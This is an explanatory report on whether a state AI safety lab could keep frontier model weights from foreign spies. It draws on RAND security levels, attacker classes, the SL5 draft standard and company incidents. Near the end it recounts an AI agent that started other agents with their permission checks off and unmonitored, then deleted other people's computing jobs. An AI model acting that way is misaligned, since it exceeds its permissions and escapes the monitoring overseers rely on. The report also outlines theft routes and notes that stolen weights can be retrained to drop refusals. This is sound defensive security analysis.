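# Government-held frontier AI model weights as targets for foreign espionage

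## Model weights, a state safety lab and the question of theft

Model weights are the numbers an AI model learns in training. A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, puts text through a long series of multiplications and additions, and the weights are the numbers it multiplies by and adds. They start out random. During training, a computer feeds the model text, measures how far its prediction of the next word was from the real one, and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. After trillions of words, the weights encode nearly everything the model can do. Anyone with a copy can run the model or alter it, for instance by training it a little further until it no longer refuses dangerous requests.

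RAND (2024) defines a frontier model as one that matches or exceeds the most capable models of its time. Companies have trained all the publicly known frontier models. Some people want governments to train one as well, in a state safety lab, a government-owned body that trains and studies AI models to make AI safe. Foreign intelligence services would presumably want to copy the lab's model weights, just as they want to copy those of companies. It is unclear whether the weights would be safer from theft in government hands. Governments have secrecy laws, armed guards and counter-intelligence services that companies lack, but they have also lost some of their most closely held secrets, including the design of the atomic bomb, to spies among their own employees.

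### What a thief gets from the file

A model's weights hold, in one file, most of what made its training expensive. To reproduce the model, a rival needs the computing power, the data and the techniques its developers accumulated. To use a stolen copy, according to RAND, the rival needs only enough computing power to run the model and knowledge of its architecture, the structure the developers fixed before training began. RAND gives reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, against less than half a cent to generate a thousand tokens (about 750 words). GPT-4's training budget would therefore have paid for some 15 trillion tokens of output. These figures date from 2023 and 2024, and the models are long superseded, but a thief today still avoids the training costs and pays only to run the model.

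The file is large, but its size alone is not much of an obstacle. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion weights, according to CNAS's *Sovereign AI’s Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026), a Washington think tank's survey of government AI projects. At two bytes per weight, that is 5.6 terabytes, which would fit on a drive or two and take about twelve and a half hours to send over a one-gigabit connection. RAND counts size as a help to the defender, because a transfer of terabytes is easier to notice and stop than a transfer of a few pages. But AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) says that copying such files is trivial for someone with unthrottled access to them. Both are right, because size protects the weights only where somebody limits and monitors the connection.

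A thief who had the weights would still need chips to run them. Running a few copies takes fairly little hardware, and might be enough for an intelligence service that wants help breaking into computer networks. Running millions of copies, to speed up a whole economy or a national research programme, takes data centres full of specialised processors. The thief would also need the model's architecture, but that is a weaker barrier. RAND thinks a thief might infer the architecture from the structure of the weights, and considers it harder to protect than the weights.

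Stolen weights also don't give the thief the means to build the next model. They come without the training data, the training code, the records of failed experiments or the staff who remember why those experiments failed. The stolen copy falls behind once the victim trains a successor, so the thief has parity only for a time. How long depends on how fast frontier models are improving and how good the thief's own engineers are. However, a stolen model that is capable of AI research can do some of the missing staff's work, so keeping the staff protects the victim less as models get better at that research.

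### Tampering, stolen ideas and imitation

Theft of weights is a loss of confidentiality, while tampering is a loss of integrity. An intruder who tampers changes the weights, the training data or the hardware so that the model misbehaves in ways its owners don't know about. Copying a file requires only read access and leaves the original unchanged, but tampering requires write access or a way to reach the equipment before it arrives. AI Frontiers describes how a foreign service might insert hidden flaws into hardware on its way to the project. Tampering could be worse than theft for a safety lab, since other people would rely on its findings about which models are safe. The defences against theft and tampering differ, so a lab could be good at one and poor at the other.

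Limits on file transfers will not stop research ideas from leaking. An architecture, or a technique that halves the cost of training, is a small piece of information. RAND notes that an engineer can carry it out in memory, and that many more people need to know it than need direct access to the weights. A safety lab's ideas can also do harm if they leak. If its researchers found a way to get the same abilities from a smaller, better understood model, someone else could apply the method to the largest models available and get much stronger ones.

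A developer can also imitate a model without a break-in through distillation, which involves collecting a large number of the model's answers and training another model to reproduce them. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded in November that much of China's apparent progress in AI rests on capabilities extracted from American models. Distillation produces an approximation of the original model, not a copy of its weights, and requires access to the model's answers rather than to the machines that hold the weights. It is therefore a constant concern for a company that sells answers to the public, but would hardly concern a lab with no outside users.

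### Proposals for a state safety lab

In 2023 the British technology investor Ian Hogarth proposed what he called the Island. *Priorities for the UK Foundation Models Taskforce*, a policy paper from the London AI company Conjecture, describes it as moving research on powerful, autonomous AI out of private firms and into a highly secure facility that several countries would back and supervise.

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) worked out a similar design at more length in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*. Their consortium would have the sole right to train advanced AI. Member states would ban all other training runs above a set amount of computing, and cloud providers would enforce the ban. The security plan borrows heavily from nuclear weapons work. It includes an air gap (no network connection between the sensitive systems and the outside world), encrypted hardware, biometric locks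 and patrols. Scientists would know only their own part of the project, undergo background checks and have their private lives monitored, and leakers would face prison. The paper cites the Manhattan Project, the American atomic bomb programme that employed about 130,000 people at its peak, as evidence that secrets can be kept. It is an odd example, because Soviet agents inside the project passed its designs to Moscow. Hausenloy and colleagues concede that recruiting from every member country conflicts with security.

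Both of these plans assume a monopoly or near-monopoly. If they worked, there would be one set of frontier weights to guard instead of several. A national lab that opened alongside the companies would add another set to the companies' own, giving foreign spies an additional target. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) considers a national monopoly in which Washington uses its emergency powers over industrial supplies to take up so much computing power that nobody else can train frontier models. It also reports that experts disagree about how likely this is.

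Samuel Hammond's plan, in the Foundation for American Innovation's *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* (2023), comes closer to a state lab alongside the companies. He wanted the American government to build its own air-gapped data centres, perhaps under the Department of Energy, and he sorted AI research into tiers by risk. Companies would carry on with ordinary products, but for the riskiest work, including the largest training runs, they would have to work in the government's data centres under official oversight. The air gap is meant to stop a powerful AI from escaping onto the internet. It would also hinder spies, but they could still get in through staff or suppliers.

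Hammond gives several reasons for the state to train its own models rather than only study those that companies have already made. The government could fund models larger than is commercially worthwhile, and so learn what they can do years before the market produces them. It could fund designs that are inefficient but easier to understand, which companies have little reason to do. It could also run experiments that he thinks are too risky for a private firm, such as deliberately training a model to behave badly to see how the bad behaviour arises. His budget was "several billion dollars", compared with an upper estimate of $200 million for training GPT-4. Companies have increased their spending enormously since then, so staying ahead of the market would probably cost much more now.

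Others have proposed a public safety institution without its own frontier model. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) sketches an international safety project, modelled on the particle physics laboratory CERN, that would get access to models through agreements with their developers. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) likewise separates a "CERN for Frontier AI", which trains models, from a "CERN for AI Safety", which studies how to understand and control them. In June 2023, Tony Blair and William Hague proposed a British national laboratory named Sentinel, which would work with the private sector to "test, understand and control safe AI", as quoted by Times Higher Education.

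The disagreement seems to be about whether the important safety research needs weights that companies won't share or would never make. If companies let outside researchers examine their models closely enough, a state lab can do most of its work without owning anything worth stealing on this scale. But someone has to create and guard new weights if the research depends on deliberately dangerous models or on training runs with no commercial value.

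### What governments had built by late 2026

No government body is publicly known to have trained a model near the frontier. A secret programme is possible and would not show up in surveys, but the surveys are otherwise fairly thorough. CNAS counted 184 government-backed AI projects in 67 countries by the middle of 2026. About 40% of the projects that involve a model train it from scratch instead of adapting someone else's, and CNAS judges that all of these lag far behind the frontier. Around two thirds have fewer than 70 billion weights, a fortieth of the number in Kimi K3.

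The American government has the money and supercomputers to do more, but so far it has chosen to work through companies. The U.S. Department of Energy (2026) announced a series of scientific models in August, the first of which is Genesis-Science-1. According to Arcee AI's *Announcing Genesis-Science-1, an Open-Weight Model for Scientific Research* (2026), Arcee, a private firm, finds the computing power and trains the model, while the national laboratories supply scientific material and check the results. Another company, Reflection AI, is to be the model provider at the national laboratories, according to Axios' *Reflection AI to power Genesis Mission* (2026). Both firms publish their weights for anyone to download, so no one needs to steal them. The prominent developers in China are also companies, though the House Homeland Security Committee describes them as backed by state policy and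 capital.

Several governments have institutes that test models trained by others. The British government made Hogarth chair of its AI taskforce in June 2023, but the body that grew out of it, now the AI Security Institute, studies and tests companies' models and is not an Island. The plans to enlarge its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, are for more testing. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes that the center run better platforms for finding dangerous capabilities in frontier models. OpenAI's policy blueprint of June 2026, as summarised by the Institute for Security and Technology (2026), would make the center the government's main evaluator of such models. Testers can often do this work by sending questions to a model on the company's servers, whereas an institute that trains a frontier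 model has the complete weights from the start and has to keep them secure.

There is no record of a state lab defending frontier model weights. Evidence of how well one could do so has to come from how companies protect their own weights and how governments have protected other secrets.

### Safer than which company?

Suppose a state safety lab and a company each hold the weights of an equally capable frontier model, and the same foreign intelligence service wants a copy. Which is more likely to have its weights stolen within, say, a year? The question has three versions, one for each kind of company the lab could be compared with.

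The state lab's security is likely to compare best with that of a typical company at or near the frontier. But the lab might be more secure only because the company is careless, and that would be weak evidence for government ownership. The best-defended company is a harder comparison, and a fairer one if the government could choose where the work takes place, since it would be unlikely to choose an average firm. If the lab can't protect weights better than that company, it might still be worth building for its research, but not for security.

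The hardest comparison for a state lab is with a company whose security the government has helped to strengthen. Officials vet the staff, pass on warnings from the intelligence services, and help to design the buildings and test the defences, while the company keeps the model. In principle, the government could give a company much of the protection that people expect a state lab to have. Any advantage the lab still has must then come from government ownership itself, or from something that goes with it, such as having no customers. Hammond's plan, which would have company researchers do the riskiest work inside government data centres, falls between a company with this kind of help and a state lab, and real arrangements may well do the same.

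In all three versions the answer depends on defence, target value and exposure. Defence is how hard it is for an attacker of a given skill to steal the weights, which RAND rates on a five-step scale. Target value is what the foreign service would gain from the weights, which determines how hard it will try to get them. Exposure covers the people, machines, sites and connections through which someone could reach them. A made-up example shows why defence alone isn't enough to answer the question. Suppose a foreign service makes ten independent attempts on a company in a year, each with a 5% chance of success. The chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. If a state lab halves the chance per attempt to 2.5%, but its weights are valuable enough that the service makes twenty attempts, the chance is 1 − 0.975^20, also about 40%.

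Most companies have to keep their models available online for customers, and RAND points out that this limits how far they can isolate the models. A state lab could stay off the internet altogether, but it would lose some of that advantage if it opened its models to academics and other outside scientists, as Hammond wanted.

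## What it means for weights to be protected

Whether weights are protected depends on who is trying to steal them. A server room that keeps out a bored teenager might not keep out a foreign intelligence service, so calling a lab's weights "secure" means little without naming an attacker and giving some idea of that attacker's money, time and skill. Even a mathematical proof of security covers only some attacks. When the American standards agency NIST was choosing a new encryption standard in the late 1990s, one candidate cipher, DFC, came with a proof that it resisted certain kinds of attack. According to NIST's *Status Report on the First Round*, other researchers then attacked cut-down versions of it with methods outside the proof's mathematical model. DFC's designers agreed that provable security "is not a panacea outside its domain of applicability", though they still thought it worth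 having.

Whether weights are protected therefore depends on both the defence and the specified attacker. A fair comparison between a state lab and a company must assume the same attacker for both, and "a foreign intelligence service" is too vague a description.

### Five classes of attacker

For its 2024 framework, the source of the SL1 to SL5 scale, RAND interviewed 32 experts, including national security officials and senior security staff at AI companies, and sorted attacks into five classes by the resources behind them. Each security level is the defence that should stop the class with the same number. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a RAND follow-up, reprints the definitions, which this table condenses.

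| Class | People | Time | Budget, up to | Examples | Level that should stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One person with limited expertise | Days | $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers | SL1 |
| 2 | One capable professional | Weeks | $10,000 | Professional hackers after easy targets | SL2 |
| 3 | Ten experienced professionals, or one insider | Months | $1 million | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | SL3 |
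| 4 | 100 specialists with state backing | A year | $10 million | Standard operations of leading intelligence services | SL4 |
| 5 | 1,000 specialists, years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | Top-priority operations of the most capable states | SL5 |

The classes describe operations rather than organisations. RAND estimates that the top cyber powers can each mount more than 100 class 4 operations a year, but class 5 covers only the handful they care about most. For example, whether a lab needs SL4 or SL5 against China depends on how high a priority the lab is for China.

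Insiders fit awkwardly into class 3. A disgruntled researcher has far less money than a crime syndicate but starts with access, and RAND groups the two because stopping them takes a similar investment. An employee recruited by a foreign service is harder to classify. Classes 4 and 5 include the recruitment of human sources, so that employee is part of a state operation and can draw on its resources.

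### Routes to the weights

RAND lists 38 attack vectors, or ways of getting closer to the weights, in nine groups. Four are familiar from computer security: running unauthorised code, misusing genuine passwords and accounts, breaking the system that controls access, and bypassing that system, for instance by finding a less well-guarded copy. A fifth group is specific to AI and includes reconstructing or imitating a model from its answers. The remaining four are: eavesdropping and reaching into isolated networks; gaining physical access, up to armed break-in and military takeover; compromising suppliers; and bribing, extorting or planting staff.

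The experts rated how feasible each vector was for each class of attacker, assuming the victim was an average technology company with SL1 defences. They judged eight vectors infeasible for classes 1 to 3 but feasible for states. A company that has only faced criminals may have no defence against those eight. The experts agreed fairly well about ordinary hacking but much less about spies, suppliers and physical intrusion, where there is less public research.

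Strength against one group of attacks does not make up for weakness against another. Excellent network security does not stop a cleaner from carrying out a drive, so a lab's security level is roughly its level against the group of attacks it defends against least well. A state lab with armed guards but badly maintained software would still be badly protected.

### What each level requires

SL1 means using modern commercial tools sensibly. The developer keeps sensitive data in-house, logs access to it, requires two-factor authentication and relies on a reputable cloud provider's data centres. At SL2 the developer applies ordinary good practice everywhere. The weights are stored only on servers, not on laptops, guards control entry to the data centre, and outsiders review the defences. SL2 does not account for insiders, although RAND considers them one of the biggest risks to a system at that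 level.

SL3 protections are designed for an attacker who may already be inside. The developer reduces the number of people with access to the weights, and they must use a software interface that makes copying difficult. Sensitive operations need more than one person's approval, and the developer checks its suppliers, including those for air conditioning. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are at or just below this level.

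At SL4, the first level designed to defend against states, the developer stops relying on software at the critical points. Hardware limits how fast data can leave the machines that hold the weights. Confidential computing protects the weights while they are in use by having the processor isolate the data it is working on from the rest of the computer. The developer also vets its investors and occasionally tests its employees' integrity.

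SL5 requires weights that are not in production use to be kept on a completely isolated network. Nobody may enter the room where they are stored unsupervised. Hardware and software must come from the lab itself or from an extremely reliable source, and the whole system must have protection equivalent to that for Top Secret compartmented intelligence. If a fault stops the system, engineers are not allowed to plug in an outside device to diagnose it.

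The top three levels also call for independent layers of security, with two at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. If each layer has an even chance of stopping a given attacker, the attacker gets through two layers 25% of the time, four about 6% and eight about 0.4%. These odds hold only if the layers are independent. If one administrator has the keys to all eight, anyone with that administrator's access can get through them all.

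RAND wrote in 2024 that SL5 was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from the national security community. Its experts mostly agreed on SL1 and SL2, but their views on the top levels ranged from believing that SL3 measures would stop everyone to believing that no system could seriously hinder a class 5 operation. Some insisted that only a few dozen people at most should have access to the weights, while others thought a limit that strict was unnecessary or unworkable. RAND also defines SL5 more tentatively than the lower levels, saying that an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most of its attackers, while systems at the lower levels "can likely thwart" theirs.

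### The SL5 standard and its lead times

In March 2026, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues published *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a preliminary draft of what SL5 would involve in practice. They wrote it for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that brings together security staff from AI companies, data centre operators and government specialists. The draft has 43 controls in 10 families, which range from access control and staff vetting to supply chains and communications. It supplements NIST's general catalogue of security controls and includes only controls that take years to prepare, so a lab would need many others as well.

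The standard's central idea is the weight enclave, a set of machines in a single building that hold the weights and run only approved code. Enclaves sit inside a larger air-gapped network where researchers do the rest of their work. A hardware limit on outgoing data is meant to make theft over the network impractical even if every other measure fails. Thiergart and colleagues don't specify the limit, but a model the size of Kimi K3, which takes half a day to send at one gigabit per second, would take 17 months at one megabit per second. The slower connection could still carry about 20,000 words of plain text every second. RAND's experts argued heatedly about such limits, with some calling them extremely useful and others calling them ineffective and harmful to legitimate work. The limit shifts much of the burden of preventing theft from the network to guards, because it cannot stop someone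 from walking out with a drive, and the standard itself requires staff to move large files between enclaves on encrypted physical media.

Thiergart and colleagues aim to make SL5 available to AI companies by 2028 or 2029, so that a company could switch it on within six months of deciding to. Three parts of the preparation take much longer than six months:

- The buildings need continuous walls, floors and ceilings with no gaps, shielding against stray radio signals that could reveal what the machines are doing, and entrances with two interlocking doors. Most of this has to go in during construction.
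- The AI chips need to keep the weights hidden even from the computer that hosts them. Manufacturers must design this in before they finalise a chip for production, and Thiergart and colleagues find that current commercial chips fall short. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for example, rely on the host's processor for part of their isolation, and commercial designs generally don't consider physical attacks.
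- The staff need vetting in proportion to their access, on a five-tier scale. Only people in the top tier may enter the protected areas without an escort, and two of them must be present at all times. A company has to build up a supply of such people before it needs them.

*The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, says that on the default path AI will likely be automating AI research before anyone reaches SL5.

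A new state lab could build to this standard from the start, while companies have to adapt existing offices, researchers and habits. In May 2025, some researchers still kept weights on their laptops, according to Thiergart's conference talk *Security* (2025). A state lab could also more easily obtain some things that the draft standard treats as depending on government cooperation, such as encryption devices that the National Security Agency certifies for official use. Its vetting could draw on government records, whereas companies have to rely on what private investigators can lawfully find.

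But the lab would begin with no building, security team or vetted researchers. If a government approved it in early 2027 and construction and hiring took three years, it would open in 2030, after the date by which companies hope to have SL5 available. State ownership wouldn't get it the chips any sooner either, since it would presumably buy them from the same manufacturers. In the meantime, the lab could wait, which would leave it with nothing to steal but also no frontier model to study, or it could start training in temporary premises with weaker security. It would be under strong pressure to start early, because a safety lab that studies outdated models loses much of its purpose, so its first weights might well be its worst protected.

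### Controls, certificates and real attacks

A lab might say that it has put a list of controls in place, that somebody has certified it, or that it would withstand a real attack. Evidence for one of these claims is often weak evidence for the next.

An auditor can check a list of controls fairly easily, but such lists are incomplete. RAND describes its benchmarks as "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime", and as estimates of the minimum each security level needs. A lab could meet every item and still have a forgotten copy of the weights on a backup server.

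The value of a security certificate depends on the inspection behind it. Under the draft SL5 standard, the company's own chief security officer or site security manager accredits the site. Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether this gives meaningful assurance compared with accreditation by a government. A state lab that handled classified information would have a government accreditor, but one part of the state would then be inspecting another.

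Attempted break-ins provide the best evidence of whether a system can resist attack. From SL3 upwards, RAND wants elite outside teams to attack the system with full access to its design and code. At SL4, the lab also stages attempts to extract the weights. These exercises find real flaws, but no hired team has the thousand people and billion dollars that a state could commit to an attack.

Rigorous checking works where people apply it, so the remaining flaws tend to be elsewhere, and a capable attacker will look there. *The HACMS program* (2017) recounts how John Regehr, a programming language researcher, built a tool to stress-test compilers, the programs that translate source code into machine instructions, and found 325 bugs. One of the compilers, CompCert, came with a mathematical proof of correctness. Its middle stages had none of the bugs that the tool found in every other compiler,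 but a part that the proof didn't cover had bugs, as did the proof's assumptions about the hardware.

### A lab that has never detected a theft

If a lab has held frontier weights for three years and never detected a theft, its defences may have stopped several serious attempts, or no capable intelligence service may have tried. It is also quite possible that one succeeded and nobody noticed, because copying a file leaves the original unchanged.

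The clean record is more reassuring if the lab would have been likely to notice a theft. Suppose an outsider, before looking at the record, puts the chance of a theft at 20%, and the lab's monitoring would catch 30% of thefts. After three years without an alarm, the chance that a theft has happened is 0.2 × 0.7 / (0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8), or about 15%. If the monitoring would catch 90% of thefts, the chance falls to about 2%.

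The lower detection rate seems more accurate for attacks by states. RAND reports that most intrusions by advanced groups go undiscovered for years, and many of the national security experts it interviewed said the vast majority of the top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, gives the recent example of BRICKSTORM, a backdoor that Chinese state hackers created in widely used business infrastructure and that went unnoticed for a long time (FDD, 2026).

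Under this definition, a lab with SL2 defences is unprotected even if no state has attacked it. A lab that has caught several intruders may be better protected than one that has recorded none, because it has shown that it can detect them.

### Why ideas are harder to contain than weights

A state lab would also have research ideas to protect, such as training methods and model designs. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call these algorithmic insights and extend the 2024 framework to them, drawing on a workshop and interviews with 20 experts. They keep the framework's five classes of attacker but expand its list of attack vectors to 44. The six new ones include drawing ideas out of employees in conversation, reading over their shoulders and approaching former employees.

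Weights are a large file that a lab can keep in a few places. Research ideas are spread across code, documents, chat messages, slides and people's heads, and researchers can't work without sharing them. Workshop participants thought that even the attention mechanism behind the transformer, the design that today's language models use, could have leaked through a casual conversation at a party.

A stolen idea can also stay useful for longer than stolen weights in some ways. The weights give the thief one model, while a better training method can improve every model the thief later builds, if the thief has the chips and engineers to use it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite research finding that better algorithms for language models halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023.

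Their main remedy is to divide the work into compartments open only to those who need them. At the second level, this is an informal habit of sharing on a need-to-know basis. The third level makes it formal, with access lists and codewords. At the fourth, encryption separates the compartments' data, so that a planted employee can reach only one compartment. At the fifth, nobody works in more than one of the top compartments, remote work on the protected ideas is banned, and the measures include travel restrictions and on-site living quarters. These limits are severe for a research institute, because AI researchers often make progress by combining ideas from different areas. The experts also disagreed about the physical measures. Some from traditional cybersecurity doubted that shielded rooms and soundproofing were worth the money, while most of those from intelligence thought them essential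 against states.

A lab can aim for different levels of security for its weights and its ideas. A safety lab might have good reason to do this, because it would want other developers to adopt many of its findings.

### Is any of this enough against a determined state?

Some people think that no file in use can be kept from a sufficiently determined state. Weights can be stored encrypted, but Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that the data must exist unencrypted inside the chip during computation, which makes the chip itself a target. The people who maintain the machines and the suppliers who provide them are also possible points of entry. A class 5 operation has years to find one weak point and can use techniques unknown to the defenders.

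Defences can make a theft slower and more expensive, even though the objection may well be right about a theft that a state pursues for years at any price. Thiergart says of the effort to reach SL5 that "for sure we can make it a lot more expensive for adversaries". If a class 4 operation could steal a lab's weights, a top service can try for them in one of the hundred or more such operations it runs that year. If only a class 5 operation could succeed, the state has to choose between the weights and its other top intelligence priorities, because it can run only a handful of those.

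An attacker's costs are hard to measure. In a 1990s experiment described in a *Conference Report* on computer assurance, researchers at Chalmers University asked students to break into a system and recorded how long they took. The times seemed to follow an exponential distribution with a mean of four hours, which would give the students a 95% chance of success within twelve hours. Nobody can run that experiment with a foreign intelligence service. RAND adds that a state pays less for an attack than its price suggests, because the state can reuse tools and access it already has. But it risks losing them, because a victim who discovers the attack can expose the software flaw behind it and spoil other operations that depend on the same flaw.

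Delaying a theft also helps. If a lab releases a much better model every year and a theft takes eighteen months longer, the thief gets a model that the lab has already replaced.

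## How well companies protect their weights

A state lab would need only modest security to be better protected against foreign spies than today's leading AI companies. On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security reviews put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3, the level on RAND's scale that should stop crime syndicates and lone insiders but not states. The newspaper attributed the rating to two unnamed people familiar with the matter, and Reuters could not verify the story, according to Faisal. Brianna Rosen, who used to work for the National Security Council and has examined how both developers protect themselves, told the newspaper on the record that they "are not even fully at Rand SL-3".

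Anthropic replied that RAND had made the assessments without access to the company's internal systems. This objection is reasonable, but it doesn't show that the rating is too low, because outside assessors can't see a company's hidden flaws or its undisclosed defences.

### What Anthropic concedes

Anthropic's own risk reports are better evidence, because a company has little reason to exaggerate how easily its weights could be stolen. In the February 2026 edition, Anthropic described its ASL-3 safeguards, which apply to its more capable models and are different from RAND's SL3. They are meant to protect the weights against most attackers outside governments, including criminals, hacktivists and corporate spies. They are not meant to stop state programmes that specifically target the company, about ten other groups with state-level resources, or "sophisticated insiders", which Anthropic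 defines as anyone who has lasting access to systems that process the weights or can request temporary access to them.

This definition more or less settles the argument about Anthropic's rating. RAND's SL3 is designed to protect against attackers who may already be inside, so a company that does not aim to protect against employees with access to the relevant systems has not fully reached it. OpenAI's rating depends more on Rosen and the newspaper's two sources.

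Anthropic kept the same limits in its August report. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the document, Anthropic admitted that it can't stop states that use chains of zero-days (software flaws still unknown to the software's maker) and said that no other frontier developer can either.

Both reports list ten protections. Some make copying harder. The network limits how fast data can leave sensitive areas, a second employee must approve access to the weights, and technical controls stop anyone from writing the weights to cloud storage outside the company's perimeter. Several others make a stolen password less useful. Staff log in with physical security keys, powerful accounts have to log in again every hour, and the system rejects sensitive commands from unapproved locations. These are serious measures, and security has probably improved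 since The Washington Times (2024) described the protections at some leading labs as "pitiful", based on the consultancy Gladstone AI's interviews with insiders. But outsiders can't easily tell how well the ten protections work. In the August report, Anthropic blacked out caveats on six of them without indicating which.

Anthropic's August report covers a "Model 2", which is for internal use only and is somewhat more capable than anything the company had released. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, complains that Anthropic still gives it only ASL-3 protection, although its theft would be "extremely bad". *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay on securing such internal models, proposes requiring them to withstand at least RAND's class 4, the standard operations of leading intelligence services. According to the essay, OpenAI is unusual in accepting, in its safety framework, that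 internal models may need more security than public ones. An internal model is the closest thing a company has to the model a state safety lab would hold, since neither has outside customers. It should be easier to isolate than a product, so companies have less excuse for giving it only the same protection.

Anthropic expects protecting its weights to get harder. It keeps adding computing power from providers whose security varies, which gives attackers more places to try. It is also closing off other ways of exploiting its models, such as by checking customers more strictly and making it harder to copy a model through its answers, which makes stealing the weights relatively more attractive. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026), which covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026, found that attackers who use AI can work faster and against more targets with fewer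 resources. If AI makes an attacker's staff, time and money go further, an operation with a class 3 budget may now be able to do some of what used to take a class 4 budget, and a company that stays at SL3 becomes less safe.

### Thefts and break-ins so far

Nobody has publicly confirmed a theft of frontier model weights. This is weak evidence that none has happened, since thefts are hard to detect and victims may keep quiet. The lack of confirmed thefts is unlikely to reflect a lack of foreign interest. In testimony to a House committee in April, Mahmood (2026), who directs AI policy at the America First Policy Institute, argued that China is short of capital, talent and chips, so it must increasingly compete by illegitimate means.

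Weaker models have leaked through people outside the company who had received the weights legitimately. In February 2023 Meta gave approved researchers the weights of LLaMA, a family of language models, and within about a week somebody had posted them online. In January 2024 a model from the French company Mistral appeared on a public website, and its chief executive blamed an employee of a customer with early access. A state lab that shared its weights with universities would run the same risk, even if its own building were secure.

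The best documented theft from a frontier developer was by Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google. Starting in May 2022, Ding copied confidential material into a note-taking program on a company laptop, turned the notes into PDF files and uploaded them to a personal cloud account. The files ran to thousands of pages and described Google's AI chips and the software that links thousands of them into one supercomputer. Meanwhile, Ding was setting up an AI company in China. *Google engineer stole AI secrets for China, Senate hears in explosive testimony* (Macias, 2026) reports that a former CIA officer told senators Ding used the stolen technology to build that company. In January 2026, a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. The espionage counts required proof that Ding intended or knew that the theft would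 benefit a foreign government or its agents.

Ding did not take weights, and a limit on large transfers would not have stopped this theft. Google, one of the most technically capable companies in the world, was also slow to detect it. It found the 2022 uploads only at the end of 2023, after learning that Ding had presented the new company to investors in Beijing. Ding had also got a colleague to scan an access badge at a Google office to hide a trip to China. An intelligence service could do much more than one employee with ordinary software and a helpful co-worker.

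OpenAI has also lost research information. The New York Times reported in July 2024 that a hacker had got into the company's internal messaging systems in early 2023 and taken details from staff discussions of its technology. The hacker didn't reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. Executives told staff but not the public or the FBI, because they believed that the hacker was a private individual and that no customer data had been stolen. There could well be other break-ins that haven't been made public.

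Anthropic's recent incidents involve unauthorised use and failed monitoring rather than theft. In the spring of 2026, a few contractors at firms that label data for the company exploited a flaw to get a key to models they weren't supposed to use. One was Mythos Preview, among Anthropic's most capable models at the time, which they could use for about two weeks. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning of it, and that nobody took weights. But Anthropic learned of it from an outside tip, after the route had been open for several weeks.

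The article's title refers to a separate failure on the same platforms, which did not involve weights. For almost a year, a setting switched off the filters meant to block dangerous biology questions from about 50,000 contract workers. It also switched off the record of what the filters would have caught, which hid the failure. A fault in the monitoring of weights could go unnoticed in the same way.

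In another incident, described in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, an employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a group of computers with very sensitive resources. Old instructions led the agent to start other agents with their permission checks turned off, and Anthropic's monitoring covered none of these. The company found out only because one of the agents deleted a large number of other people's computing jobs. Anthropic thinks the deletion was an accident but has no monitoring record to check. A human spy, or an agent working for one, would try to avoid such noticeable damage. Anthropic has since added controls that would probably have prevented the incident, but its monitoring still doesn't cover every employee on such machines.

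Anthropic appears often here partly because it publishes a lot about its failures. A company or secret government lab that published nothing would look better on this kind of evidence.

### Do companies spend too little on security?

Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser who also led intelligence operations at the National Security Agency, told the Financial Times that AI companies' spending on cybersecurity doesn't match what they say about the dangers of AI. She thinks they could do much more and should be required to (Mehta, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*).

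The economic argument for her view is that most of the harm from a theft would fall on people outside the company. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a theft would cost the company $10 billion and everyone else $90 billion, and that a security measure costing $500 million a year would cut the annual chance of theft by two percentage points. The measure would save the company an expected $200 million a year, which is less than it costs, so even a careful, rational company would turn it down. Counting everyone's losses, it would save an expected $2 billion a year, four times its cost.

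The gap between a company's loss and the harm to its country may be widest when a state steals the model. An intelligence service that stole a model to break into foreign networks would probably use it quietly. The company would keep its model and its customers and might never discover the theft, so it could lose almost nothing even if the damage to its country was enormous. It would lose far more to a rival that sold the stolen model openly.

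Strict security also slows research. According to Rosen, the companies would need to cut their systems off from outside networks, control their suppliers more tightly and restrict what employees can access. Researchers get less done when they have to request access to each other's work or wait for a second person to approve an experiment. A company that accepts these delays risks falling behind competitors that don't. It may be willing to adopt the measures only if its competitors have to as well.

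Companies have their own reasons to prevent theft, since the weights are among their most valuable assets and commercial theft can nearly ruin a firm. In 2011 the Chinese wind turbine maker Sinovel recruited an employee of its American supplier AMSC to steal the software that controlled the turbines. AMSC lost more than $1 billion in market value and almost 700 jobs, over half its workforce. A US jury convicted Sinovel in 2018. AMSC had a strong incentive to protect its software, but such an incentive doesn't guarantee that a company can prevent theft, especially by a well-placed employee.

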